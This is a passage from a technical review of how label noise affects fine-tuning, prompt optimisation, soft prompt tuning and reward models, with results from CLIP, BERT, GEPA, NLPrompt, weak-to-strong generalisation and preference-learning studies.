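For 100 prompts, 1,000 reviews and δ = 0.05, the last term is 6.2 percentage points. For 10,000 prompts it is 7.8, so having 100 times as many prompts adds only 1.6 points. "Error" here means disagreement with the recorded labels. Noise weakens the guarantee because, at ε = 0.2, a difference of 6.2 points in measured accuracy corresponds to 10.3 points in true accuracy.

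Specifying which 200 of the company's 1,000 labels are wrong takes more than 700 bits, while a choice among 100 prompts carries less than 7 bits. Unlike a fine-tuned network, the chosen prompt therefore can't store the individual errors.

Real optimisers write new candidates as they go, so there is no fixed list of K prompts. Akinwande and colleagues instead use a language model to assign a probability to every possible prompt in advance. Minus the logarithm of the chosen prompt's probability then replaces log K in a slightly different version of the formula, so a short, natural prompt adds much less to the bound than a long, unusual one. In a test on ImageNet classification with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the bound guaranteed an error of at most 32%, within 6 percentage points of the actual test error.

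Guarantees are much weaker with few examples. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, optimised prompts for Gemini 2.0 Flash to detect hate speech in online comments, and scored each prompt on at most 160 examples:

| Prompt | Error on the examples used | Error on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 17.5% to 20% | 14.5% |
| Optimised for accuracy alone | 8.7% | 14.1% |
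| Optimised for accuracy and high probability | 13.1% | 11.2% |

Searching for accuracy alone more than halved the error on the examples but barely changed it on the test data. It produced a 30-word question about prejudice, group characteristics and intent to harm. The third prompt was "Is this hate speech?" Prompts found by search can therefore overfit even without added label noise, although with so few examples some of these differences may be due to chance. The best guarantee was also loose, allowing an error of up to 46.8% for the prompt that was wrong on 11.2% of test comments.

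### Optimisers that read individual mistakes

Some optimisers also use the labels to write the prompt. In *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), each round runs an existing prompt on three training examples. A language model then reads the outputs, the reasoning and written feedback on the results, and proposes a new instruction. If the new instruction scores better on the same three examples, GEPA scores it on a separate validation set and adds it to a pool. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

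GEPA raised the average score over four tasks by 12.4 points with Qwen3-8B and by 14.3 with GPT-4.1 mini. An earlier optimiser, MIPROv2, raised it by 6.3 and 7.0. These tasks had no added label noise.

With ε = 0.2, about half of all batches of three would contain at least one wrong label. The larger problem is which examples appear to be mistakes. If a prompt is right on 90% of reviews, it disagrees with the recorded label on 26% of them. In 18 of those 26 percentage points, the prompt is right and the label is wrong. The share grows as the prompt improves:

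| True accuracy of the prompt | Apparent mistakes that are really correct answers |
|---|---|
| 70% | 37% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 95% | 83% |
| 99% | 96% |

This resembles the late stage of fine-tuning, when wrong labels produce most of the gradient. Suppose a favourable review mentions the lighting and carries the label "negative". A language model that has to explain the "mistake" might write a rule that reviews mentioning the lighting are negative. GEPA's prompts can contain details of this kind. For a question-answering task, GEPA turned a one-line instruction into a long list of observations, including a sample search for the population of the Madeira archipelago, probably taken from a training question.

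The bound from the previous subsection gives less protection here. A long prompt full of specific rules has a low probability under a language model, so it counts as a choice from an enormous list. It can also hold far more than 7 bits of information about individual examples.

GEPA's validation step provides a second defence. In three of the four tasks, the validation set had 300 examples, and the language model that writes the prompts never read them. If label errors are random, a rule written for one mislabelled review will rarely raise the average score on other reviews. In experiments without added noise, Agrawal and colleagues also found that reflectively written instructions had a smaller gap between validation and test scores than earlier work on prompt optimisation had reported.

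GEPA may be more vulnerable to label noise when it chooses which prompts to develop further, because it favours prompts that score best on at least one validation example, even if their average is lower. A prompt can score best on a mislabelled example by misclassifying it. A single wrong label could therefore lead GEPA to keep developing a poor prompt, although it would still use the average to pick the final one.

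MIPROv2 searches over instructions and demonstrations together. It builds its demonstrations from runs scored as successful, which should remove most random label errors. If the model is right on 90% of reviews and ε = 0.2, its answer agrees with the label on 74% of them, including 2% where both are wrong. About 3% of the demonstrations would then have a wrong label, instead of 20%. An optimiser that copied labelled examples straight from the data would not filter out these errors, so its prompt would have the same weaknesses as any other prompt with noisy demonstrations.

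The points above rest on argument, because limited searches up to October 2026 found no published experiment that tests a text-prompt optimiser for language models with added label noise. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) notes that studies of automatic prompt optimisation generally assume correct labels. *Auto-Prompt Generation is Not Robust* (2024) tests optimisers on altered input texts but leaves the labels unchanged. We have good reason to expect simple searches to tolerate random label errors and less reason to expect this of GEPA, but we found no direct comparison of either with fine-tuning on noisy labels.

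### Soft prompts in an image-text model

The evidence on soft prompts is better, but most of it comes from experiments on images. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which are networks that turn images and text into vectors. To classify a photograph without further training, a developer writes a phrase such as "A photo of a beagle" for each class and picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. Soft prompt tuning replaces "A photo of a" with trained vectors that all classes share. The class name stays in place, and both encoders stay fixed.

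Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?*, tested this method on eight image datasets. They trained 16 vectors on 16 images per class, for 50 epochs, and averaged four runs with different training images. For each noise rate, they replaced the labels of that share of images with random other classes. They compared soft prompts with two methods that use the same CLIP model. A linear probe trains a new classifier on the image vectors, and text-encoder fine-tuning trains all the weights of the text encoder. The table gives average accuracy over four datasets, covering pet breeds, food, textures and human actions:

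| Method | Clean | 12.5% noise | 25% noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt tuning | 75.2 | 71.5 | 68.4 | 61.1 |
| Text-encoder fine-tuning | 73.3 | 63.1 | 54.5 | 36.7 |
| Linear probe | 63.5 | 55.3 | 48.2 | 31.7 |

At 50% label noise, soft prompt tuning lost 14 points of accuracy, fine-tuning lost 37 and the linear probe lost 32. Soft prompts and fine-tuning started only 2 points apart, so a floor effect like the one that complicated Wang and colleagues' results doesn't explain the difference. Wu and colleagues also took an image model pretrained on ImageNet instead of CLIP's data and fine-tuned it on textures and actions. Its accuracy fell sharply at 25% and 50% noise too, although the different pretraining makes that comparison less direct.

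Prompt tuning can have low sensitivity to label noise and still do worse than no training. With handwritten prompts and no training, CLIP averaged 66.7 on the same four datasets. Soft prompt tuning was only slightly better at 25% noise and clearly worse at 50%. At 50% noise, the tuned prompt did worse than the handwritten prompt on five of the full set of eight datasets. On pet breeds, it scored 73.1, compared with 85.8 for the handwritten prompt.

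### Fixed class names and pretrained knowledge

Wu and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time to find the source of its robustness. Averaged over the same four datasets, the results were:

| What training could change | Clean | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vectors only | 75.2 | 61.1 |
| Class names only | 73.2 | 43.7 |
| Shared vectors and class names | 73.4 | 41.1 |
| A linear classifier that starts from CLIP's text vectors | 71.6 | 37.9 |

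Training the class names made little difference with clean labels, but it lowered performance by 17 to 20 points at 50% noise. Wrong labels can pull a trainable name such as "beagle" towards photographs of other breeds. When the names are fixed, training can only adjust the vectors shared by all classes, so it can't adjust "beagle" separately.

The fixed text encoder also matters because it holds what CLIP learned about how classes relate to each other. Training it on noisy labels reduced accuracy at 50% noise to 36.7%. A linear classifier initialised with CLIP's text vectors did better than one initialised randomly, but later training could overwrite those vectors. Wu and colleagues also tested CLIP with random, untrained vectors before the class names. It still classified 41% of the pets correctly on average, so much of its knowledge must be accessible through the names alone.

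This is a strong pretrained prior, similar to familiar labels such as "positive" in a text prompt. It may not carry over to soft prompts whose output comes from a newly trained classifier. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with BERT, prompt tuning trained a classifier along with the vectors and still lost less performance than full fine-tuning. The small number of trained values may therefore help even without fixed class names, but the two experiments are too different to separate the effects.

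### Errors that the model finds plausible

In the main experiment, a mislabelled beagle could end up as any other breed. Wu and colleagues also tested "confusion noise", where each wrong label is the incorrect class that CLIP itself finds most probable. The supplement to *Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?* gives results for seven datasets at 50% noise, including these:

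| Dataset | Soft prompt, random | Soft prompt, confusion | Linear probe, random | Linear probe, confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 73.1 | 66.6 | 46.4 | 41.4 |
| Flowers | 71.8 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 45.9 |
| Aircraft | 19.1 | 18.0 | 22.0 | 15.4 |
| Objects (Caltech101) | 70.1 | 70.9 | 56.2 | 56.3 |

(The linear probe scored about 10 points higher on pet breeds here than in the experiment above, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be mixed.)

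Confusion noise did more harm than random noise on six of the seven datasets. On average, it lowered the soft prompt's accuracy by another 1.7 points and the linear probe's by another 6.8. For soft prompts, the effect was large only on pet breeds, and most of the other differences were no bigger than the variation between runs. Soft prompts lost less accuracy than we might have expected, given that these errors match the preferences that otherwise protect them. This is evidence against a purely random explanation of their robustness, although the linear probe did better on aircraft under random noise.

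### Soft prompts still overfit

In *NLPrompt*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2024) found much larger drops in accuracy with the standard cross-entropy loss. Like Wu and colleagues, they used CLIP, 16 shared vectors and 16 images per class, but they trained for 200 epochs instead of 50. On pet breeds at 50% symmetric noise, their soft prompt scored 47.0, while Wu and colleagues' scored 73.1. On the five datasets both teams used, their average was 54.4 and Wu and colleagues' was 64.4. Longer training is the most obvious explanation, since it also hurts fine-tuned models, but other differences between the set-ups may have contributed.

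Replacing cross-entropy reduces the damage. Wu and colleagues used generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability of the recorded label and q is 0.7. Pan and colleagues used mean absolute error, which adds up the differences between the predicted probabilities and the label. Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision–Language Models*, applied the softmax function twice before computing cross-entropy. We can compare the losses on the company's 1,000 reviews at the point where the model gives every true class a probability of 0.99:

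| Loss | Pull of 800 correct labels | Pull of 200 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 8 | 198 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Mean absolute error | 15.8 | 4.0 |
| Double softmax | 4.3 | 2.9 |

All three alternatives reduce the influence of labels that the model considers very improbable. This is sensible when the model's prior is good, but it also reduces the influence of correct labels for examples that the model gets badly wrong.

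NLPrompt combines two losses to limit this cost. It assigns each image to a class by its similarity to the class texts, under the constraint that every class receives the same number of images. Where the assignment agrees with the recorded label, it uses cross-entropy, and elsewhere it uses mean absolute error. Average accuracy over seven datasets was:

| Training method | 25% symmetric | 50% symmetric | 75% symmetric | 50% class-dependent |
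|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.6 | 52.9 | 28.8 | 38.5 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 77.5 | 71.4 | 53.7 | 61.3 |
| NLPrompt | 79.0 | 74.6 | 62.4 | 68.3 |

In the last column, half the images of each class carry the label of one particular other class. The labels then can't show which of the two classes is correct, so NLPrompt's 68.3 must depend heavily on what CLIP learned in pretraining. A separate test on flowers shows that a robust loss can score lower than cross-entropy when most labels are right. At 10% noise, mean absolute error scored 88.5 and cross-entropy 92.7, while at 50% noise they scored 85.2 and 79.4.

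Li and colleagues trained on the full training sets of nine datasets, so their result doesn't depend on having only 16 images per class. With 40% symmetric noise, ordinary soft prompt tuning averaged 78.1. With 40% of each class's labels moved to one other class, it averaged 54.8, below CLIP's score of a little over 62 without training. Prompts tuned with their double-softmax loss scored 81.1 under the first kind of noise and 79.3 under the second.

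Li and colleagues also found that mislabelled images produced very large gradients early in training, whereas Wu and colleagues had reported that soft prompts suppress the gradients of wrong labels. The two findings are compatible. Li and colleagues measured the gradient at the output scores, where a wrong label produces a large gradient if the model is confident. Wu and colleagues measured it at the trained vectors and compared it with a linear probe's. A large gradient at the scores can have less effect on vectors that all the classes share.

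*TecoPrompt* (Shao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) goes further and rewrites suspicious labels. It uses the same kind of class assignment as NLPrompt, but changes a label only if the assignment has stayed the same, with high confidence, for several epochs (eight by default). On pet breeds with 50% noise, 296 training labels were wrong. The method rewrote 234 labels and got 222 of them right. It also replaced six correct labels with wrong ones, sometimes confusing similar breeds such as Bengal and Egyptian Mau cats. With 50% class-dependent noise, it averaged 73.9 across NLPrompt's seven datasets.

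Artificial noise may exaggerate the value of these methods. On Food101N, a set of food photographs with naturally noisy labels from the web, ordinary soft prompt tuning scored 69.5, NLPrompt 76.5 and TecoPrompt 78.7. TecoPrompt's 9-point gain is useful but much smaller than its 35-point lead over cross-entropy with 50% class-dependent noise.

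## Random and systematic errors: what the asymmetry requires of the labels

In most of the experiments so far, researchers flipped labels at random. Annotators, keyword rules and labelling models make errors that follow patterns, so we need to know how far the asymmetry depends on randomness. The argument for it has five premises:

1. For every kind of input, the correct label is still the most probable one.
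2. Nothing in an input helps to predict whether its label is wrong.
3. The pretrained prior is right about the task.
4. Fine-tuning runs long enough for the model to memorise individual labels.
5. The prompt contains few labels.

If all five conditions hold, correct labels outnumber wrong ones everywhere, and a fine-tuned model learns the task first. It can fit the wrong labels only by memorising them one at a time, which it can do if training runs long enough. A prompted model has already learned the task, and a few wrong labels are weak evidence against what it has learned.

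The premises about training length, prompt length and the prior often fail in practice. Early stopping prevented most of BERT's performance drop on IMDB at 20% noise, so a company that stops training in time may see little asymmetry. Kossen and colleagues found that long prompts full of random labels made models much less confident in correct answers. And when a model has to guess who wrote a private message, pretraining can't make up for wrong demonstrations. The two premises about the label errors need closer examination.

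### When the most probable label is the right one

Take all texts of one kind, x, whose true class is i. An annotator records class j with probability T(i,j | x), and the model gives class j the probability q_j. The average cross-entropy loss on these texts is

L = −Σ_j T(i,j | x) log q_j

For a single label, the gradient with respect to each output score is the predicted probability minus the label. Its average over many labels is q_j − T(i,j | x), which is zero for every class only when the model's probabilities match those of the recorded labels. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, fine-tuning therefore reproduces the probabilities of the recorded labels, including their errors.

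A classifier normally answers with the class it considers most probable. After such training, its answer on these texts is right if

T(i,i | x) > T(i,j | x) for every other class j

and wrong if some other class has a higher probability than the true one. With two classes, more than half of the labels must be right. With ten classes, 11% can be enough if the errors spread evenly, because each wrong class then gets only 9.9%.

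Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues note that researchers usually assume this condition when they create artificial noise, but they state it for the transition matrix, and it can hold there while failing on one kind of text. In the earlier irony example, the condition holds for ironic reviews if they are merely harder to label, because 60% of their labels are still right. It fails if annotators always take irony literally, although the matrix is the same in both cases.

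The noise rate is therefore a poor predictor of how much accuracy falls. Suppose a fifth of the reviews are ironic, and annotators take irony literally 40% of the time but make no other mistakes. The noise rate is 8%, and with unlimited data the fine-tuned model still classifies every review correctly. If annotators take irony literally 60% of the time, the noise rate rises to 12%, but the model gets every ironic review wrong and its accuracy drops to 80%. Symmetric noise of 45% would not reduce accuracy at all with unlimited data.

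Because real datasets are limited, predictable errors can do harm even where the correct label is still the most common one. By the earlier rule of thumb, a model trained with 40% label noise on ironic reviews needs about 1/(1 − 0.8)² = 25 times as many of them as it would with correct labels. At 20% noise, it needs about 2.8 times as many. The first premise therefore determines whether any number of labels is enough, and the second affects how many a company needs.

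### The same 200 errors, random or systematic

The company's 1,000 film reviews include 200 ironic ones. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the correct rule agrees with 80% of them. No general rule is expected to do better, so a model can get above 80% on the training labels only by memorising individual errors. A rule that takes irony literally is correct on 80% of the reviews and agrees with about 68% of the labels.

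Now suppose the annotators mislabel exactly the 200 ironic reviews. The correct rule still agrees with 80% of the labels, but the literal rule agrees with all of them. A model can fit these errors without memorising anything, and learning the literal rule will also raise its score on new reviews labelled by the same people.

In fine-tuning with random flips, about 160 of the 200 ironic reviews still have correct labels, and these outnumber the 40 wrong ones. With systematic errors, none of them do, so the model learns the literal rule. Early stopping doesn't help if the validation set has the same errors, because the literal rule scores 100% on it and the correct rule scores 80%.

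The model's prior affects how easy the errors are to detect during training. If the model reads irony correctly at the start, the 200 wrong labels have high losses for a while, and a filter that removes high-loss examples could catch them. If the model already takes irony literally, the wrong labels have low losses from the first step, and the filter would keep them all.

**Demonstrations.** The earlier Bayesian calculation can be adapted to irony. Suppose pretraining favours the correct reading of irony over the literal one by 99 to 1, and the model assigns an 80% probability to each label following whichever rule applies. Plain reviews fit both rules equally well, so they leave the odds unchanged, but each ironic review with a literal label divides the odds by 4. After three such reviews the odds still favour the correct reading by 1.5 to 1, and after four they favour the literal one by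 2.6 to 1. If the company picks ten demonstrations at random, about 12% of prompts contain four or more ironic reviews, so average accuracy falls by about 2.4 points.

If pretraining instead favours the literal reading by 99 to 1, the model gets ironic reviews wrong even when annotators label them correctly, because ten demonstrations rarely contain enough ironic reviews to change its reading.

Suppose a prompt search includes one instruction that explains irony and another that tells the model to judge the literal wording, and that the model can follow both. With random flips, the first scores 80% on average and the second 68%, so the search picks the right one. With systematic errors, the first still scores 80% but the second scores 100%, so the search picks the wrong one, and scoring them on more reviews only makes that choice more certain. An optimiser that reads individual mistakes would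 easily find the literal rule, since every apparent mistake of the correct prompt is an ironic review. If the model takes irony literally by default, an ordinary prompt already scores 100%, and the company would see no reason to change it.

The table gives the expected accuracy on correctly labelled test reviews, for fine-tuning with enough data that stops before memorisation:

| Route | Correct labels | 20% random errors | All ironic reviews mislabelled |
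|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, either prior | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Prompt search, either prior | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Ten demonstrations, prior right | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Ten demonstrations, prior shares the error | 82 | 81 | 80 |

Under these assumptions, the asymmetry doesn't require random errors. In the last column, fine-tuning loses 20 points and prompting with the right prior loses 2. But prompting does well only because it makes little use of the labels. An instruction with no demonstrations would score 100. If the prior contains the same error as the labels, prompting again loses only 2 points, but fine-tuning is never worse than prompting and is much better when the labels are correct.

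The advantage of prompting also depends on having few demonstrations, because adding more helps against random label errors but hurts against systematic ones. With 50 randomly chosen demonstrations, almost every prompt would contain at least four ironic reviews, and accuracy would fall to about 80%. Choosing demonstrations by similarity could have the same effect with only ten, because those retrieved for an ironic test review may also be ironic and therefore have wrong labels.

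Real models don't match this calculation exactly. The experiment closest to a shared error used confusion noise in CLIP, where each wrong label was the model's most probable mistake. This noise did somewhat more harm than random noise.

### Massive label noise and the dispute over it

Image classifiers can tolerate heavy label noise in training while the correct label remains the most common. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added copies with random labels. On MNIST's handwritten digits, they added up to 100 random labels for each correct one. At that level, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, including about 10 that were right by chance, and each wrong digit had about 10. A small convolutional network still reached 91% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with ten random labels per correct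 one, a larger network reached 85%.

To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, these networks needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one (22,000 labels in total), and about 10,000 when there were 50 (510,000 in total). Rolnick and colleagues also found that losing correct labels did more harm than gaining wrong ones. Flipping labels in a dataset of fixed size does both, so the results of Rolnick and colleagues look more favourable than those of most flipping experiments.

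They then made the errors favour particular classes, with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. Performance stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one. It made little difference whether the errors favoured easily confused digits. The cross-entropy calculation predicts this, but the errors depended only on the true class, so a badly written 1 was no more likely to be labelled 7 than a clear one.

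*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue on the forum LessWrong, uses this result in an argument about AI safety. Simplicia, the optimist, asks why biased human ratings should lead to disaster rather than a small loss of performance, given that networks can learn digits from mostly wrong labels. A reply in the discussion cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best prediction of their answers then includes those errors, so a model trained on the answers will learn them too.

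One commenter took the robustness result as evidence that this isn't an obviously fatal problem. A critic replied that the correct label had always remained the most probable one, and that accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50% once a wrong label became equally probable. The first commenter answered that labelling many, but not most, 1s as 7s is also a regular and easily described error, and that it had done little harm.

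The critic's explanation was essentially the calculation above. If 20% of the 1s are labeled 7, the network gives 7 a probability of about 20% and still answers 1. The other side objected that accuracy should then stay flat until the two labels are equally common, but the published curves fall earlier. Limited data could explain this, since Rolnick and colleagues found that networks need more correctly labeled examples as noise rises.

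The critic is right that the experiment doesn't answer the worry. Systematic human error makes the wrong label the most probable one for a recognisable kind of image, and Rolnick and colleagues never tested that case. Their result shows that a bias towards one wrong class can be harmless, but not how often human raters make the more serious kind of error or how bad the consequences would be.

In a 2015 essay, Paul Christiano distinguished two ways a system could label videos. It could predict what a person would answer, or it could understand the videos in roughly the way a person does. The two would differ on a video that shows only an offer of $100 to anyone who labels it an apple. If the training data contain many examples of an error, a model with enough capacity has to reproduce that error to minimise its loss. But the labels can't determine what the model does in situations the data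 don't cover, which depends on pretraining and on how the developers train it.

### Errors from keyword rules

Labels assigned by keyword rules give direct evidence of how errors that depend on the text affect fine-tuning. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models on Yorùbá and Hausa news, using topic labels assigned from lists of words such as the names of African countries and capitals. About 33% of the Yorùbá labels and 50% of the Hausa labels were wrong. Accuracy on Hausa was up to 35% lower than with correct labels, whereas random errors in 70% of the labels lowered accuracy by only about 10% on the English AG News data.

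The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments differ in more than the pattern of errors. The Hausa dataset has 2,045 training texts and AG News has 108,000, so the model trained on Hausa had far fewer correct labels to offset the errors. The languages and the versions of BERT also differ. Testing random flips at 50% on the same Hausa texts would have isolated the effect of the pattern.

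The losses that Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues measured support the same conclusion. Under random noise on AG News, wrong labels could be distinguished by their high losses when training stopped. Under the keyword rules, they were much harder to tell from correct ones because BERT fitted both about equally fast. This may be because a rule based on a word in the text is easy for a model to learn.

Zhu reports in his thesis that pretrained models often learn the errors in such automatic labelling faster than the correct labels. Early stopping still works, but only with a small set of correct validation labels. This fits the irony example, where the wrong rule scores highest on a noisy validation set.

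### Labels written by language models

Ye, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, allow a fairer comparison, because they used several kinds of noise on the same texts. They fine-tuned BERT on SemEval, a dataset of 1,749 training sentences in which a model has to classify the relation between two things into one of nine types. They chose a 50% noise rate for the artificial errors because language models made errors at about that rate on this task. The models labelled the sentences without demonstrations, and their accuracy in the table comes from the test set:

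| Source of the training labels | Accuracy of the labels or labeller | Accuracy of fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise | 50.0 | 65.1 |
| Instance-dependent noise | 50.0 | 59.8 |
| Class-dependent noise | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| Llama-3-70b | 47.5 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 52.7 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405b | 55.2 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 56.5 | 58.6 |
| Mixtral-8x22b | 42.7 | 49.3 |

With symmetric noise, BERT was 15 points more accurate than its training labels. With class-dependent noise, half the labels of each class were changed to one other class, so the correct label was no longer more common than the wrong one, and BERT was less accurate than its labels. When language models labelled the data, BERT's accuracy ranged from 0.4 points below its labeller's to 7.6 points above, so it removed some of the errors but far fewer than under symmetric noise.

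The errors in the model-written labels still weren't fully systematic. Ye and colleagues developed a correction method that uses the labels of similar texts to list likely true labels for each suspicious example, then trains a second model to choose among them. Without any correct validation labels, the method raised accuracy from 51.6 to 64.3 with the labels from Llama-3-70b. If Llama-3-70b had mislabelled every similar text in the same way, the neighbouring labels would have provided little information for correcting the errors.

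Fine-tuned models also stay close to newer labellers. In Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, the labels came from gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B. The researchers compared prompting a language model directly with fine-tuning a smaller model on language-model labels, and with fine-tuning on correct ones. The F1 scores on correctly labelled test data were:

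| Dataset | Fine-tuned on correct labels | Fine-tuned on language-model labels | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoiseBench | 94.8 | 84.4 | 83.5 |
| CDR | 85.4 | 71.2 | 74.2 |
| OntoNotes | 82.0 | 65.5 | 66.2 |
| Wikigold | 79.7 | 70.3 | 73.4 |

The fine-tuned model's accuracy stayed within about 3 points of the prompted model's, and was 9 to 17 points lower than when it was fine-tuned on correct labels. This resembles the case in which the prior shares the annotators' error. A company that fine-tunes on the labelling model's labels gets most of the errors it would get by prompting that model directly. Correcting the labels therefore affects accuracy much more than the choice between the two methods.

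The pattern of errors also depended on the prompt. On NoiseBench, wrong entity types made up 28.5% of gpt-oss-120b's errors with one prompt and 50.2% with another. Merdjanovska and colleagues designed losses that leave out probable errors of one type, such as missed names. The best loss for each dataset raised average F1 by 0.8 to 2.0 points with DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. These gains are useful but small compared with the gap in F1 between training on noisy labels and training on correct ones.

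### Weak-to-strong generalisation

A stronger model may already have learned enough to give different answers from a weaker labeller. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) fine-tuned large models on the labels of smaller ones and found that the larger models often became more accurate than the labels. The setting resembles people having to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are.

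Their experiments with simulated labellers show how much this depends on the pattern of the errors. When the student could easily imitate the labeller's errors, it did only slightly better than the labeller. It also agreed with the labeller on test data much more often than the labeller was right, so the two must have shared some wrong answers. The paper argues that if the errors are completely unpredictable, a student with enough data should do much better than its labeller.

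The LessWrong commenters disagreed about what the main results showed. The critic estimated from the published graphs that about 60% of the weak labels on the language tasks were right. A mid-sized student agreed with about 90% of the correct labels and 70% of the wrong ones. The student would then reject a correct label on 6% of all examples and copy a wrong one on 28%. The critic concluded that copied errors were the main obstacle to higher accuracy.

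Another commenter pointed out that two models will share some mistakes even if both learn from correct labels, because some examples are hard for any model. The 28% is therefore an upper limit on copying. Students with more computing power also agreed less with the wrong labels, which counts against the idea that a more capable model must copy more. By the same estimate, the student was correct about 66% of the time, 6 percentage points more often than its labels.

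Later theory supports a limited version of the claim. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error in classification. The bounds imply that the student's success depends on the quality of its weak teacher, and that developers should avoid training for too long on the teacher's labels. For regression, where a model predicts numbers instead of classes, the paper proves that under certain assumptions the student beats its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. Developers can measure that disagreement without any correct labels, but they would need some to check whether the assumptions hold.

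### Mixing cheap and good labels

A company can usually buy a few better labels. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a fixed budget between many cheap labels and fewer good ones. They used two-class versions of language tasks like those of Burns and colleagues. They trained a small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, on 8,000 correct labels and used it to generate the cheap ones. They then trained the main model, Llama-3 8B, on the cheap labels followed by the good ones, with early stopping in both stages.

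In one study, a good label cost $1 and a cheap one $0.10, in a fictitious currency. With a budget of up to about $64, buying only cheap labels worked best. Between $256 and $512, a mixture did best, and from about $1,024, it was best to buy only good labels. The model learned roughly what the task was from the cheap labels. Once more of them added little, good labels were worth their higher price.

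Mallen and Belrose also tried a combination of fine-tuning and prompting. They put two demonstrations with cheap labels before each example during fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracy over three tasks, each time with the best mixture of labels for the budget:

| Method | $17 | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 60 | 70 | 77 | 82 | 87 |
| Fine-tuning with two demonstrations | 63 | 75 | 77 | 84 | 88 |
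| In-context learning only | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |

The largest gain from the demonstrations was 5 points, at a budget of $65. The other gains were 0 to 3 points, and the standard deviations over three runs were 1 to 7 points, so only the gain at $65 stands out. Mallen and Belrose suggest that the demonstrations help by making the task more salient to the model.

In this combination, label quality mattered a lot for fine-tuning but hardly at all for the demonstrations. The asymmetry therefore appeared within a single model, with errors from a real labeller instead of random flips. However, each prompt contained only a few demonstrations, while fine-tuning often used hundreds of labels. The model could also learn what the labels meant from fine-tuning, so it had little need to learn this from the prompt.

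In-context learning alone did no better with a larger budget. Its accuracy of 58% was not far above the 50% expected from guessing on the balanced test sets. The prompts used the labels "0" and "1", which have no familiar meaning for the task, so the model's prior helped less than it does with "positive" and "negative". A method this close to guessing has little accuracy to lose to label noise. At $65, the company would still do better to fine-tune on the cheap labels.

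Larger models needed fewer good labels. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, 1,024 good labels didn't reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but 256 brought out most of the 70B model's. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten. Differences in its training and in OpenAI's fine-tuning service may explain part of that result, so the comparison between the two Llama models is better evidence about the effect of size.

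## Preference data and reward models

A label such as "positive" suits a film review, but most requests to an assistant have many acceptable answers. Developers therefore often collect preference pairs by showing someone two responses to the same request and recording which one that person prefers. In a mislabeled pair, the preferred and rejected responses are swapped.

### From choices to rewards

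To learn from such pairs, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each response a number, its reward, and assumes that a judge prefers response A to response B with probability

p = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. With a reward difference of 1, the better response wins 73% of the time, and with a difference of 2.20 it wins 90%. Adding the same number to both rewards changes nothing, so only differences have a meaning.

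A reward model is a language model that developers fine-tune to produce these rewards. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, describe the usual design. An extra linear layer turns the model's final internal state into a single number, and the loss for each pair is

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

This is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier with two classes, "the first response is better" and "the second response is better". *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) points out that exchanging the two responses flips the label. A reward model is therefore a fine-tuned classifier, and reversed labels affect it as they affect other fine-tuned classifiers.

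Under the Bradley-Terry model, even a careful judge sometimes chooses the response with the lower reward. When the rewards differ by 2.20, this happens one time in ten. The noise rate ε therefore has to exclude this ordinary variation and measure only the share of pairs in which something reversed the judge's choice.

### What random flips do to the rewards

If random flips reverse a share ε of the choices, the formula for noisy validation labels applies again, and the better response wins in the recorded data with probability

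ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With enough data, the reward model fits this probability instead of p. At ε = 0.2, a true preference of 0.9 becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. The reward difference falls from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. Other preferences change as follows:

| True preference | Recorded preference | True reward difference | Fitted reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
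| 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

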